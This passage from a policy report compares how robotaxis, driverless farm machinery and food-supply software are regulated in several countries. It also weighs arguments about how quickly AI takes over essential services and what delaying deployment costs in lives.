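The 12 school bus citations came over about 50 days, or roughly seven a month. Suppose we want 95% confidence that a repair has cut that rate by at least 90%, to 0.7 a month. As with deaths in RAND's calculation, the average number expected over the waiting period must be at least 3:

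3.0 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 4.3 months without a single citation

School buses hardly run in summer, so April to early November includes about five months of normal service. If Waymo had no citations after March, its cars had probably improved a great deal by then. But a car is cited only if a camera records it and an official issues a ticket. NHTSA should be able to establish through its query whether the incidents also stopped.

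Federal follow-up isn't designed to show whether a repair works. After a recall, a company must send NHTSA eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the repair. That is useful when owners ignore recall letters, but Waymo can report 100% from the start. A more useful report would count how many times its cars encountered a stopped school bus or a closed lane, and how many times they responded incorrectly.

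There is also a good argument for the way Waymo handled these defects. It found the cause of the school bus problem within weeks, and one correction reached every car. Five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo in Austin, and a software update can't correct how people drive. Regulators would do harm if they made a company wait for paperwork before installing an obvious improvement. They could still ask for evidence before letting the cars return to the place where they failed, as California is now doing.

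### Blocked emergency vehicles

The crash reporting order also doesn't cover a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without touching it. In July 2026 NHTSA demanded information from robotaxi companies about vehicles getting in the way of emergency crews. Until then, most public evidence, such as San Francisco's records of the December 2025 blackout, came from cities.

Stopping in the road is harder to classify as a defect than driving into a construction zone, because a car that stops when its software can't resolve a situation may be working as designed. NHTSA would have to argue that the design itself creates an unreasonable risk. One ambulance's delay might also have several causes, such as a traffic jam, a dead battery or a remote agent who was busy with another car.

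After the Fourth of July jam, San Francisco asked the state for rules on how robotaxis should operate around major events. The city knows the date and place of these events months ahead, so it could tell companies which streets to avoid. But it can't penalize companies that ignore those instructions unless the state gives it that power.

### California's notices and deadlines

Until 2026, California police had no good way to penalize a driverless car for a traffic violation, because police write tickets to drivers. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and could only tell the company about it.

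Since July 2026, an officer has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it to the DMV, usually within 72 hours. The notice carries no automatic fine, so a single one costs the company little. Its main value is as a record that lets the DMV see when a mistake is repeated, without having to rely on viral videos and the company's own account.

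The state also requires companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. San Francisco's dispatchers waited far longer during the December blackout. Officials can send an electronic order to keep driverless cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

The deadlines should help most with a single fire or crash. Answering the phone quickly doesn't move a car that has no signal, and a car stuck in a traffic jam can't leave within two minutes, regardless of its software.

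The DMV can also restrict a permit, for example by limiting the number of cars, their speed or the roads they use. This makes it easier to act early. Suspending Waymo altogether over a problem on freeways would have cancelled about 51,000 rides a day in California. The November order let its cars keep operating on city streets.

### Britain, China and the European Union

Other governments check more before a driverless vehicle goes on the road, and some settle in advance who is responsible when it goes wrong.

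| Place | Who lets the vehicle operate | Who pays or answers for a crash | What the company must report | Who can suspend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | States, where they require a permit | Depends on state law and the courts | Crashes, to NHTSA, and whatever the state requires | The state. NHTSA can require a recall |
| Britain | National government, with local consent for taxi-like services | The insurer pays first. The authorized company answers for the driving | Safety information and incidents | National government |
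| China | National ministries approve models, cities approve roads and services | Usually the owner or operator first, who can then claim from the manufacturer | Serious accidents, within about a day in test programs | City authorities and national ministries |
| European Union | National authorities, under common technical rules | Depends on national law, plus EU product liability | Safety-critical events, to the approval authority | National authorities |

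Britain has the clearest division of responsibility. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take legal responsibility for how an authorized vehicle drives itself. Someone in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way it drives while the system is on, though they remain responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. The vehicle must be as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver, a higher standard than the average human driver Waymo compares its vehicles with.

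The Act makes it a crime to give the government false safety information or withhold it, and the penalties are heavier if someone then dies or is seriously injured. Managers can be liable as well as the company, so if a company in Britain left out what Cruise left out, its managers could be prosecuted. Local authorities also have more power than American cities, because a driverless taxi service needs the consent of whoever licenses taxis in the area. Most of this is untested. The government plans to bring the full system into force in late 2027 and is allowing small pilot services first.

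China splits authority over driverless vehicles between national and local government. The industry ministry approves vehicle models, while cities choose the streets and license the services. Under Shenzhen's rules, the owner or operator of a driverless car must pay for a crash that is the car's fault, but can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

China's 2023 national guidelines also require at least one remote safety worker for every three fully driverless taxis. At that ratio, Waymo would need about 1,500 people on duty if all 4,488 of its vehicles were in service. It had about 70 in February 2026. A Chinese operator should therefore find it easier to handle a sudden surge. The rule didn't prevent the stoppage in Wuhan. Chinese officials may know much more than the public about what caused it.

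In the European Union, a national authority has to approve a type of driverless vehicle before a company can sell it. The first common rules, from 2022, limited approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Each country then decides where the vehicles may drive. Germany, where Waymo plans to start operating, requires a named technical supervisor who can switch the vehicle off remotely. German state authorities approve the operating area. A new EU directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, makes it easier for people injured by defective software, including harmful updates, to claim compensation.

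Approval before launch might have kept a badly designed car off the road, but it would not necessarily have caught Waymo's school bus defect. The defect arrived in a routine update nearly five years after the company opened its driverless service to the public. A regulator could require approval for every update that changes how a car drives. This might have stopped Waymo's August release, if the tests had included a stopped school bus, but it might also have delayed the November repair while children were still getting on and off buses. A sensible compromise would be to let companies install urgent repairs immediately but require them to test each one against earlier failures and publish the results.

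## Who oversees automated farms and food supply?

In most of the United States, a farmer can run a driverless tractor without permission. California is the main exception, because it bars driverless tractors from fields where employees are working. From January 2027 the European Union will require supervision and safeguards for many driverless farm machines, though ordinary tractors come under a different law. No country appears to make companies report accidents with these machines the way the United States makes robotaxi companies report crashes.

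American oversight of farm and food automation depends on who or what could be harmed, so no single agency sees the whole system.

| Machine | Main American overseer | Whom or what the rules protect |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless tractor | Workplace safety agencies | Employees |
| Spraying drone | Federal Aviation Administration, state pesticide regulators | Other aircraft, people nearby, the environment |
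| Milking robot | State milk inspectors, using a federal model code | People who drink the milk |
| Meat-plant machinery | Department of Agriculture, workplace safety agencies | People who eat the meat, plant workers |
| Software that orders food | No dedicated regulator | |

### California's operator rule

California's workplace safety code requires self-propelled farm equipment to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" whenever it moves under its own power. The state wrote the rule in the 1970s to prevent tractor rollovers and keep workers from jumping off moving machines, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*. An operator may control the machine from outside the normal driving position, but only within 10 feet of the controls and at no more than 2 mph. Quint Pottinger's tractor in Kentucky plants at about 3 mph, which would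 be too fast for that exception in California.

Federal rules have no equivalent requirement, as Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, acknowledged when it reviewed a request for an exception. Congress also bars federal inspectors from enforcing workplace safety rules on farms with ten or fewer employees and no temporary labor camp.

California's standards board has twice refused to change the rule. It denied a first petition, from 2019, after Cal/OSHA found a "dearth of empirical study" on the safety of such equipment. It also denied a December 2021 petition from Monarch Tractor, which makes electric tractors, and told its staff to monitor Monarch's experimental permit instead. Monarch then laid off 97 workers in November 2025, which left the board without the trial it had been waiting for (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

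Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the state's advisory committee, told the paper that unions wanted data from Californian farms that existing law made impossible to collect. That is only partly right, because companies can apply for experimental permits, and Cal/OSHA clarified in 2024 that driverless tractors may work where no employee is in the danger zone. But a tractor working in an empty field produces little evidence of how it behaves around a picking crew, which is what worries the unions.

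The committee's work led state staff to set out four options:

- Allow only light, slow, low-powered machines in fields with people.
- Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing.
- Approve each machine before sale, and require prompt reports of accidents and near misses.
- Take no new action.

By the end of August 2026 the board had not begun formal rulemaking. Meanwhile, six robots weighing about 900 pounds each were treating 200 acres of vineyard near Hopland with ultraviolet light at night. The county's agricultural commissioner thinks this is legal because no workers are in the vineyard at the time, but Cal/OSHA has not confirmed it.

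The rule is also oddly narrow. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau points out that it applies only in agriculture, so similar equipment already works without a rider in parks and along roadsides. A mower is no safer on a sports field, where children are more likely to be nearby, than in a vineyard.

### Europe's supervisor

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. There is no transition period between the old law and the new one, according to *The new Machinery Regulation is published* by CEMA, which represents Europe's farm machinery makers.

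*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) covers machines that can ensure their own safety in a working area without an operator's constant involvement. Such a machine must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. The risk assessment may call for both. Fencing might suit a greenhouse, but a machine in an open field will usually need detection.

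If a dog runs in front of a robot hoeing sugar beet, the robot has to detect the dog and stop by itself. If the situation needs a person, the robot alerts a supervisor, who may be miles away. The supervisor can stop the robot, restart it or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see its movement and working area, directly or through a camera. The robot must keep performing its safety functions whatever the supervisor orders, so a mistaken order to restart should not send it into a dog that its sensors can still detect. These limits are tighter than those on the remote agent in Austin, whose wrong answer led a Waymo to pass a school bus.

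The regulation also prevents a machine from operating when its supervisory function is inactive, which could cause problems where mobile coverage is poor. The Hexagon study covered by FarmingUK calls for equipment that can keep working safely when its connection drops. The regulation describes supervision as "non permanent", so a short gap may be acceptable, but the clause sets no time limit. If manufacturers interpret it strictly, a network failure would stop every supervised robot in the district, much as lost communications apparently stopped Baidu's cars in Wuhan, though the robots would stop in fields rather than on roads.

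The bigger uncertainty is about ordinary tractors. The regulation excludes tractors that fall under the EU's separate tractor-approval law, and systems and parts designed for them, but it covers machinery mounted on them. The duties for a purpose-built robot with no cab are therefore clearer than those for a conventional tractor with a driverless kit, even if both do the same job.

### Standards and codes of practice

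International standards fill some of the gaps, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The main one for driverless farm machines is ISO 18497, revised in 2024. Its parts include one on general design principles and one on systems that protect against obstacles. ISO 25119 covers the electronics that safety depends on, such as the controller that has to stop the tractor when a camera detects someone.

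ISO 18497 is a guide for designing automated farm machinery, so a farmer who already owns a machine needs different advice. The standard does not cover forestry or operations on public roads (ISO, 2024).

Britain's national standards body, BSI, has a code of practice for autonomous farm machines, BS 8646. According to BSI's *Use of autonomous mobile machinery in agriculture and horticulture* (2023), the code gives guidance on assessing risks, laying out the farm, training staff and maintaining the machines, and clarifies what the owner, the manufacturer and the importer should each do. Its recommendations are not legally binding, and BSI says it hopes the code will encourage more farmers to buy the machines. Australia also has a code of practice, and France and Japan have developed test protocols, according to a list by Hummel and Hipp (2024) of the German machinery association VDMA.

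Voluntary standards can still matter after an accident. John Shutske, a farm safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told California's committee that plaintiffs and defendants often turn to them first in lawsuits. In *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines*, he adds that start-ups find compliance harder than large manufacturers, which have whole teams for it.

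People who work with the standards disagree about how good they are. BSI's *Supporting the adoption of autonomous farming machinery* describes design standards as mature but adoption as lagging. According to CEMA (2025), the technical standards that manufacturers need to assess risk are unfinished. KAN, a commission of German employers, employees, government and accident insurers, reports in *Driverless* that German workplace safety representatives found the international documents unsatisfactory.

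KAN's main complaint, in *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025), is that today's driver-assistance systems on farm machines do not detect people reliably enough. It wants tests with dummies of adults and children in everyday clothes, standing, kneeling and lying down. A camera that recognizes a man standing in front of the tractor may miss a child lying in tall grass. KAN also wants the tractor's safety system to take account of whatever it is pulling, since a wide implement can hit someone the tractor has passed.

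CEMA is understandably worried about the cost of proving all this. It wants lean procedures for machines that sell in small numbers and change quickly, and it opposes compulsory checks by outside bodies. But KAN's tests would cost little compared with developing the tractor, and they cover the mistake most likely to kill someone.

### What nobody has to report

California's staff found almost no data on injuries involving driverless tractors, in the state or abroad, mainly because accident records don't distinguish driverless tractors from ordinary ones. American injury statistics recently gained codes that can identify farm robots, but the codes help only if someone reports the accident and records the type of machine.

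Existing duties to report accidents leave wide gaps. American employers generally have to tell regulators about a worker's death within eight hours, but that duty doesn't cover a near miss or an injury to a neighbor's child. EU governments have to give the European Commission accident data only every five years, and only for certain categories of machinery.

Without these reports, a repeated fault would be easier to miss than a single dramatic accident, which would probably make the news. If the same software failed to recognize a kneeling worker in Iowa and another in Saskatchewan a month later, the manufacturer might connect the two cases, but a regulator probably wouldn't. Even with accident reports, officials often couldn't calculate an accident rate, because they don't know how many machines there are. In Mendocino County, where the Hopland robots work, the agricultural commissioner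 keeps no inventory and learns about new equipment from growers, field days and public announcements.

Shutske proposes recording what the machines encounter and how their safety systems respond, including close calls. Companies could pool the results anonymously by type of sensor and job. Encounters with people are much more common than deaths, so they provide more data. Suppose 300 driverless tractors each work 500 hours a year and meet a person once every 100 hours. Together they would have 1,500 encounters a year. If the tractors stop correctly every time, we can be 95% confident that they fail in fewer than about one in 500 encounters (3 ÷ 1,500).

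Those encounters would have to include difficult conditions, such as dust, darkness and people partly hidden by crops, or the result would overstate how well the machines perform. Manufacturers might also label an embarrassing failure as a false alarm, so an outside laboratory could check a sample of the recordings. This would cost much less than approving every model in advance.

### How the law ranks roads and food

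Transport and food are both critical infrastructure, but lawmakers have usually been stricter about transport.

| | Road transport | Food |
|---|---|---|
| EU list of high-risk AI uses | Safety components in managing road traffic | Not listed |
| AI inside vehicles and machines in the EU | Mostly left to vehicle law | Mostly left to tractor and machinery law |
| EU cybersecurity law | Traffic authorities and operators of traffic systems, in the stricter group | Larger wholesalers and industrial food producers, in the lighter group |
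| Lead US departments | Homeland Security, Transportation | Agriculture, Health and Human Services |
| US crash or accident reports specific to driverless machines | Required on public roads | None |

The EU's AI Act puts the most demanding duties on AI it classes as high-risk, which includes safety components used in running road traffic, digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. An example might be software that detects a car going the wrong way on a motorway and turns the signals red. Its developer would have to manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and report serious incidents.

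Under this heading, no such duties apply to software that decides how much chicken to send to a supermarket. This is partly reasonable, because a wrong traffic signal can kill people within seconds, while a missed delivery usually leaves time to find other food. This reasoning is weaker for refrigeration, where a fault can make people ill before anyone notices it.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, in an amending law that Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarizes. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

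The amendment also moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties don't apply directly, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. Cars and tractors were already in that part. The Machinery Regulation will therefore be the main law governing a field robot's camera system, so its requirements for detecting people become more important.

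EU cybersecurity law treats food as critical, but in a lighter category than transport. The NIS2 directive generally covers food wholesalers and industrial producers with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in annual turnover. They must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. A European wholesaler with an incident like the one at United Natural Foods would have to file both. Most farms are too small to be covered, and a separately owned supermarket may also be outside the rules.

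Since September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers of connected products to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, including flaws in products sold years ago. This should help with attacks like the one on French refrigerators, because a manufacturer may know about hundreds of affected shops, while each shop knows only about its own freezers.

The United States relies more on advice, which operators such as grocery warehouses are not legally required to follow. The Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework in November 2024 that divided responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies abroad added guidance for operators who connect AI to industrial equipment, advising them to consider whether AI suits the task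 at all, test it, and keep people able to step in when it fails.

In 2022, Congress ordered CISA to write rules making it mandatory to report major cyberattacks within 72 hours. CISA's 2024 draft had special criteria for many critical sectors but none for food and agriculture, where company size alone would decide who had to report. Almost every farm would be exempt, which seems sensible. It seems less sensible to exempt a small company whose software runs on thousands of farms.

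### How strict should farm rules be?

The best case for light rules is that most fields are private and nearly empty. A farmer whose tractor plants badly loses the crop, and so has good reason to supervise it. Delaying driverless machines also leaves people exposed to pesticides and overturning tractors. KAN, which wants tougher standards, points out that at least half of accidents with manually operated farm machines happen when people climb on or off.

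Requiring advance approval could also shut out small companies. Connie Bowen, an investor in farm technology, told California's board that start-ups raising money every 18 months could not survive a wait of a year or more for permits. Miiller warned that dozens of manufacturers might submit hundreds of applications, which Cal/OSHA has too few staff to handle.

But the machines can also hurt people other than the farmer who loses the crop. A hired worker doesn't share in the savings from a driverless tractor and may have little say in how the farmer uses it. European fields are often open to walkers, and KAN wants manufacturers to assume that the public can enter the danger zone. Lighter rules are easier to defend for a fenced field with no employees than for a vineyard full of pickers, and Cal/OSHA makes roughly that distinction in its current interpretation.

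The argument about private land is also weak because tractors use public roads to move between fields. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board says the state's rules for driverless vehicles cover public roads but don't apply to farm equipment on private land. In Europe, a study of the tractor-approval law concluded that it was too early to set road requirements for driverless tractors, according to CEMA's *Assessment of Regulation 167/2013 on agricultural vehicles (Mother Regulation) is released*. For now a person can drive the tractor between fields. Pottinger needs only a few such trips a year, so regulators have little reason to hurry.

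Dependence on shared suppliers needs a different kind of rule from safety tests of individual machines. At Cal/OSHA's 2022 hearing, opponents of driverless tractors asked what would happen if hackers took over the tractors or eight of them stopped at once, according to Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA*. Eight stopped tractors are a problem for one farm, but a single software update that stopped 80,000 during planting could affect the national harvest, even if each had passed its safety test.

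To help prevent that, a government could require any supplier whose systems guide the machinery for a large share of a country's crop to release updates in stages, report outages and let owners drive by hand without its servers. Approving individual tractors or inspecting farms would do little. It would make sense to start with suppliers of automatic steering, which is already widespread, because driverless tractors are still too rare for such a rule to matter much to them.

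## What has been argued from these cases about handing other essential services to AI?

Roads and farms support the argument that people hand over dangerous physical work slowly, but they are weaker evidence about services that run entirely on software. They also bear out most of the warnings that the engineer Missy Cummings drew from early driverless cars. Neither sector shows people permanently losing control of a service, but a rough estimate suggests that if robotaxis carried half of all car trips, a sudden ban could leave more than a quarter of trips with no replacement. Some people also argue that delaying automation causes avoidable deaths, but this depends on evidence about deaths that isn't yet conclusive.

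### Do dangerous uses of AI spread slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They set out their case in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. For safety-critical uses, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can't foresee everything a complex system will encounter, so they have to learn about some of its faults from real use.
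2. Where mistakes are costly, they can expand real use only a little at a time.
3. Laws, liability and the habits of organizations slow the expansion further.
4. The handover therefore takes decades, even if the underlying AI improves quickly, and governments have time to respond.

The example given for the second premise is self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a chess program, learned the game in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took over two decades because developers had to keep each round safe.

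Narayanan and Kapoor also use the self-driving industry to argue that carelessness is bad for business. Waymo, which they consider cautious, leads the market, while Cruise lost its permit and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. That is a small sample, and Waymo also had an early start and Alphabet's money. Tesla, which they call aggressive, fits the argument less well, because its customers have driven far more miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) than Waymo has driven without a human driver. Tesla could spread its system so widely partly because owners remained responsible for supervising it.

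The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. It argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted and that general-purpose AI fits easily into existing work. A doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot without the hospital buying anything, and the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The paper also denies that automation must take two decades, since teenagers learn to drive in months and future AI may need much less data. It concedes that AI faces more barriers where it needs robots or refitted factories.

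Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests another possible reply, that AI might adapt to a job, whereas people had to reorganize jobs around earlier technologies. A dairy farmer often has to rebuild the barn for a milking robot, but software that decides benefit claims needs no new vehicles, roads or barns.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that people can have access to AI without relying on it. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included tasks like transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor accept, however, that new capabilities now reach users instantly, which was not true of the early internet.

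Both sides seem partly right, judging by the farm figures. Automatic steering is common on American grain farms, while planting with nobody in the cab is still very rare. A tool that a person corrects can spread quickly, but removing the person takes much longer. The doctor's chatbot is more like automatic steering, so its rapid spread doesn't show that hospitals will soon do without doctors. Doctors may, however, become worse at catching its rare mistakes, as Bainbridge would predict.

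Events in 2026 mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor on roads. AI advanced very quickly in software engineering and AI research, as Narayanan acknowledged in July in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), but Waymo's share of American driving was still tiny. In August, Waymo argued in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that a driverless car needs several kinds of sensor, however good its cameras are. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, said that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car can't simply try again. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying that nobody can catch up quickly, but no American competitor had found a shortcut by then, and Tesla was still far behind.

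Supermarket ordering is a better guide than robotaxis to services that consist mainly of decisions made on computers, because retailers automated it decades before most of their warehouses. Even on the road, software changes spread fast once the vehicles are in place. A Waymo software release that mishandled school buses reached most of the company's fleet within about a month. A benefits office that already runs on software could hand decisions to AI just as quickly, leaving the government much less time to respond than it has had with robotaxis.

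In a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two camps expect industries to hand over tasks to AI gradually until someone builds strong AGI, roughly an AI that can do nearly all human work. They agree that such an AI would not be a normal technology. In his July talk, Narayanan made a similar exception for AI that speeds up its own development.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also limit the argument to economic effects, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt anything. In one night, attackers exploited the refrigeration controls that French shops had installed over many years.

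### Cummings's five lessons

Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, draws lessons for AI regulation from driverless cars in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, July 2023). She assumes that driving software and chatbots both make statistical guesses based on past data. Driverless cars have failed in ways their makers did not foresee, so she expects other AI to do the same. She concludes that regulators should limit where AI operates, issue permits and stop relying on companies to police themselves, but she opposes a ban or a pause. In her slides for a later talk, *Deploying AI*, she applies the lessons to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker".

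Her first lesson is that "Human errors in operation get replaced by human errors in coding." A programmer's mistake comes at the start of the chain of events that leads to a crash, rather than at the end as a driver's usually does, and it may go unnoticed for months. Waymo's school bus defect is a good example.

But Waymo's injury record suggests that the new errors can be less frequent than the old ones. In 2023 Cummings wrote that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. Waymo has since had about half as many rear-end crashes with injuries as human drivers would have had. The two comparisons don't measure quite the same thing, but hers no longer seems to describe Waymo fairly.

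Her other lessons are that failures are hard to predict, that statistical estimates are no substitute for judgment, that AI needs maintenance, and that its effects on the wider system matter. Her example for maintenance is a Cruise car that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Cruise blamed a model that had estimated where the bus ended from the length of an ordinary bus and discarded the correct laser measurements. Cummings argues that developers must keep updating such models as the world changes. But updates can also introduce faults, as one did when it caused Waymo's school bus defect. After every change, a hospital or power company would need to retest what its AI could already do.

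The lesson about wider effects has the most support from later events. Cummings described a driver who got stuck among 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their remote staff. The same thing happened on a larger scale in Wuhan in 2026.

Her claim that these models can't tell whether their own estimates are good enough is weaker. Waymo's cars request help when their confidence is low, and in the Austin school bus case the person made the mistake. Her description of language models is also out of date. By May 2026, as Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues wrote, there was growing evidence that AI agents could work on some tasks for very long periods without getting confused. Her comparison between cars and chatbots has become more apt, though. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that driving systems are moving to the transformer,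 the design behind large language models.

California followed something close to her advice when it barred Waymo from freeways but left its city service running. This worked because a freeway is easy to define and a car can stay off it. An AI system that answers any question a nurse might type is much harder to limit. Some equipment in the food supply, such as a freezer controller, would be easier to limit than a car.

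In September 2026 Cummings was still citing accidents she had seen as a Navy pilot, in which pilots did not know whether they or the computer were in control, according to Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026). The dispute over who was responsible for the hacked French refrigerators raises a similar question.

### Could competition remove people step by step?

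In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without any AI plotting against them. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, told a similar story in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In it, companies automate one job after another, including management, and trade mostly with other automated companies. By the time people realize that this "production web" no longer serves them, they depend on it for their basic needs.

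The shared argument is roughly this:

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. Organizations that replace people with cheaper and faster machines outcompete those that don't.
3. As people leave, they lose the skills and bargaining power they would need to return.
4. Each step makes sense for whoever takes it, and nobody can stop the process alone.
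5. People may therefore end up permanently without influence over systems they depend on.

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the second premise. They expect that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using, and that market pressure and regulation will therefore keep people in charge. The table lists some signs that would count against their view.

| Possible sign | Roads in 2026 | Food in 2026 |
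|---|---|---|
| Officials can no longer order a stop | California barred driverless Waymos from freeways | Switching off milking robots or ordering software nationwide would cause serious disruption |
| Staff can no longer do the work by hand | People still drive nearly all miles | United Natural Foods kept roughly four fifths of its sales during about three weeks of disruption |
| Careless companies drive out careful ones | Cruise and Uber stopped developing robotaxis, but Tesla's supervised system spread widely | No clear case |
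| Machines trade with one another on terms nobody sets | No | Store software orders from warehouse software, but people set the rules and can override them |

Competition led companies to replace people with machines only where it was profitable. It sometimes led them to bring people back when the machines were unprofitable or weren't ready, as Kroger did for its online orders and Gatik did in its Canadian trucks.

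Tractors are a useful test of the argument because the changeover is complete. Once American farmers had given up their horses, they could not have gone back to them within a season if fuel or parts ran short, because a foal takes about three years to grow into a working horse. Farmers depended on machines but still chose what to grow and which tractor to buy. Dependence therefore disempowers people only if they also lose their say in what the machines do. The dispute over Deere's repair software is about that kind of loss, although the control went to a manufacturer rather than to AI.

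This evidence can't refute the argument in Kulveit and colleagues' paper. Farm workers who lost their jobs to tractors could move to factories and offices, where employers still needed them. The paper is about what happens when AI can do that work too. It also predicts that the worst effects will come late in the process, and the adoption of driverless vehicles has only just begun.

### How long could a government still ban robotaxis?

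The freeway ban disrupted little because people still do nearly all the driving in the United States. To see how this might change, suppose the state suspends every robotaxi overnight in a city where people make one million car trips a day. Riders who still have a car drive themselves. Buses, human taxi drivers and friends carry some of the rest.

| | Today's national share | 10% of trips | 50% of trips |
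|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi trips a day | 60 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Share whose riders can drive themselves | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| Trips that need another driver or a bus | 6 | 20,000 | 300,000 |
| Spare capacity in buses, taxis and lifts | 30,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Trips with no replacement | 0 | 0 | 280,000 |

The percentages of riders with a car and the spare capacity are guesses. They assume that when robotaxis have a 10% share, most people use them in addition to their own cars, while at 50% many households have sold their cars and there are fewer human taxi drivers. Under these assumptions, the disruption grows much faster than the robotaxis' share. The ban would be a nuisance at 10%, but at 50% it would cancel 28% of the city's car trips. If a taxi driver can make 20 trips a day, replacing those trips would take 14,000 drivers with cars.

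Car ownership matters most. If robotaxis made half of all trips and 80% of their riders could still drive themselves, only 80,000 trips would have no replacement. If robotaxis made just 10% of trips but only half of their riders could drive themselves, 20,000 trips would already have no replacement. These figures are averages over a day, and the shortage would be worse in the morning rush.

Having several operators that don't share software would also help. If three companies each carried a third of the robotaxi trips and the state suspended one, 80,000 trips would be lost even if the other two took no extra passengers. Banning robotaxis only from freeways would cancel even fewer, because most trips could take slower roads.

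A regulator could lose much of its power this way without any change in the law. California could still issue the same order, but officials would have to weigh a dangerous defect against people missing work and medical appointments.

Part of the food supply may already depend on machines that officials could not realistically shut down. If the robots that collect most of Norway's milk had a dangerous fault, officials could require a repair or stop new sales, but they could hardly switch every robot off.

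### What does delay cost in lives?

Kalra and Groves (2017) argued in *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report, that if driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers, delaying them leads to more deaths. They modelled hundreds of futures and compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly every case, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades. The model assumed that the cars would keep improving after their release.

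A simpler estimate starts from the 39,254 people killed on American roads in 2024, a figure that Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, gives. Suppose driverless cars eventually replace 10% of driving and halve the deaths on those trips:

39,254 × 0.10 × 0.5 ≈ 1,960 lives a year

If a rule delayed the whole changeover by a year, the country would lose one year of that benefit in total, or about 1,960 lives. If the cars eventually replaced half of all driving, the loss would be about 9,800 lives. At today's share, the cars would save only about one life a year, so nearly all the lives lost to a delay would be lost because later growth was slowed.

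The estimate depends heavily on how much the cars drive empty. Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California had no passenger, so its cars drove about 1.92 miles for every passenger mile. If they had half as many deaths per mile as human drivers, they would have 0.5 × 1.92 = 0.96 times as many for the same trips. Deaths would then fall by 4% instead of 50%, and a year's delay at the 10% level would mean about 160 more deaths. Waymo has so far had two fatal crashes where human drivers would have had about six. If that record held, deaths would fall by about 36%, even with the empty miles. The share of empty miles may also fall as the fleet grows.

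Cummings told the podcast The Deep View that she wanted cars "slightly better than your average human driver", a standard Waymo already seems to meet for injuries. On another podcast, the Center for Auto Safety's *Missy Cummings*, she said she didn't think anyone knew what "safe enough" meant. Waymo meeting the standard also wouldn't justify letting every company operate, because a rule based on the best company's record would allow companies with no record.

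A serious failure can also delay the technology more than caution does, as it did at Cruise. California's freeway ban still allows city rides, so it probably leads to far fewer deaths than holding back the whole industry for a year would. It could save lives if it prevents a crash that would turn the public against the cars.

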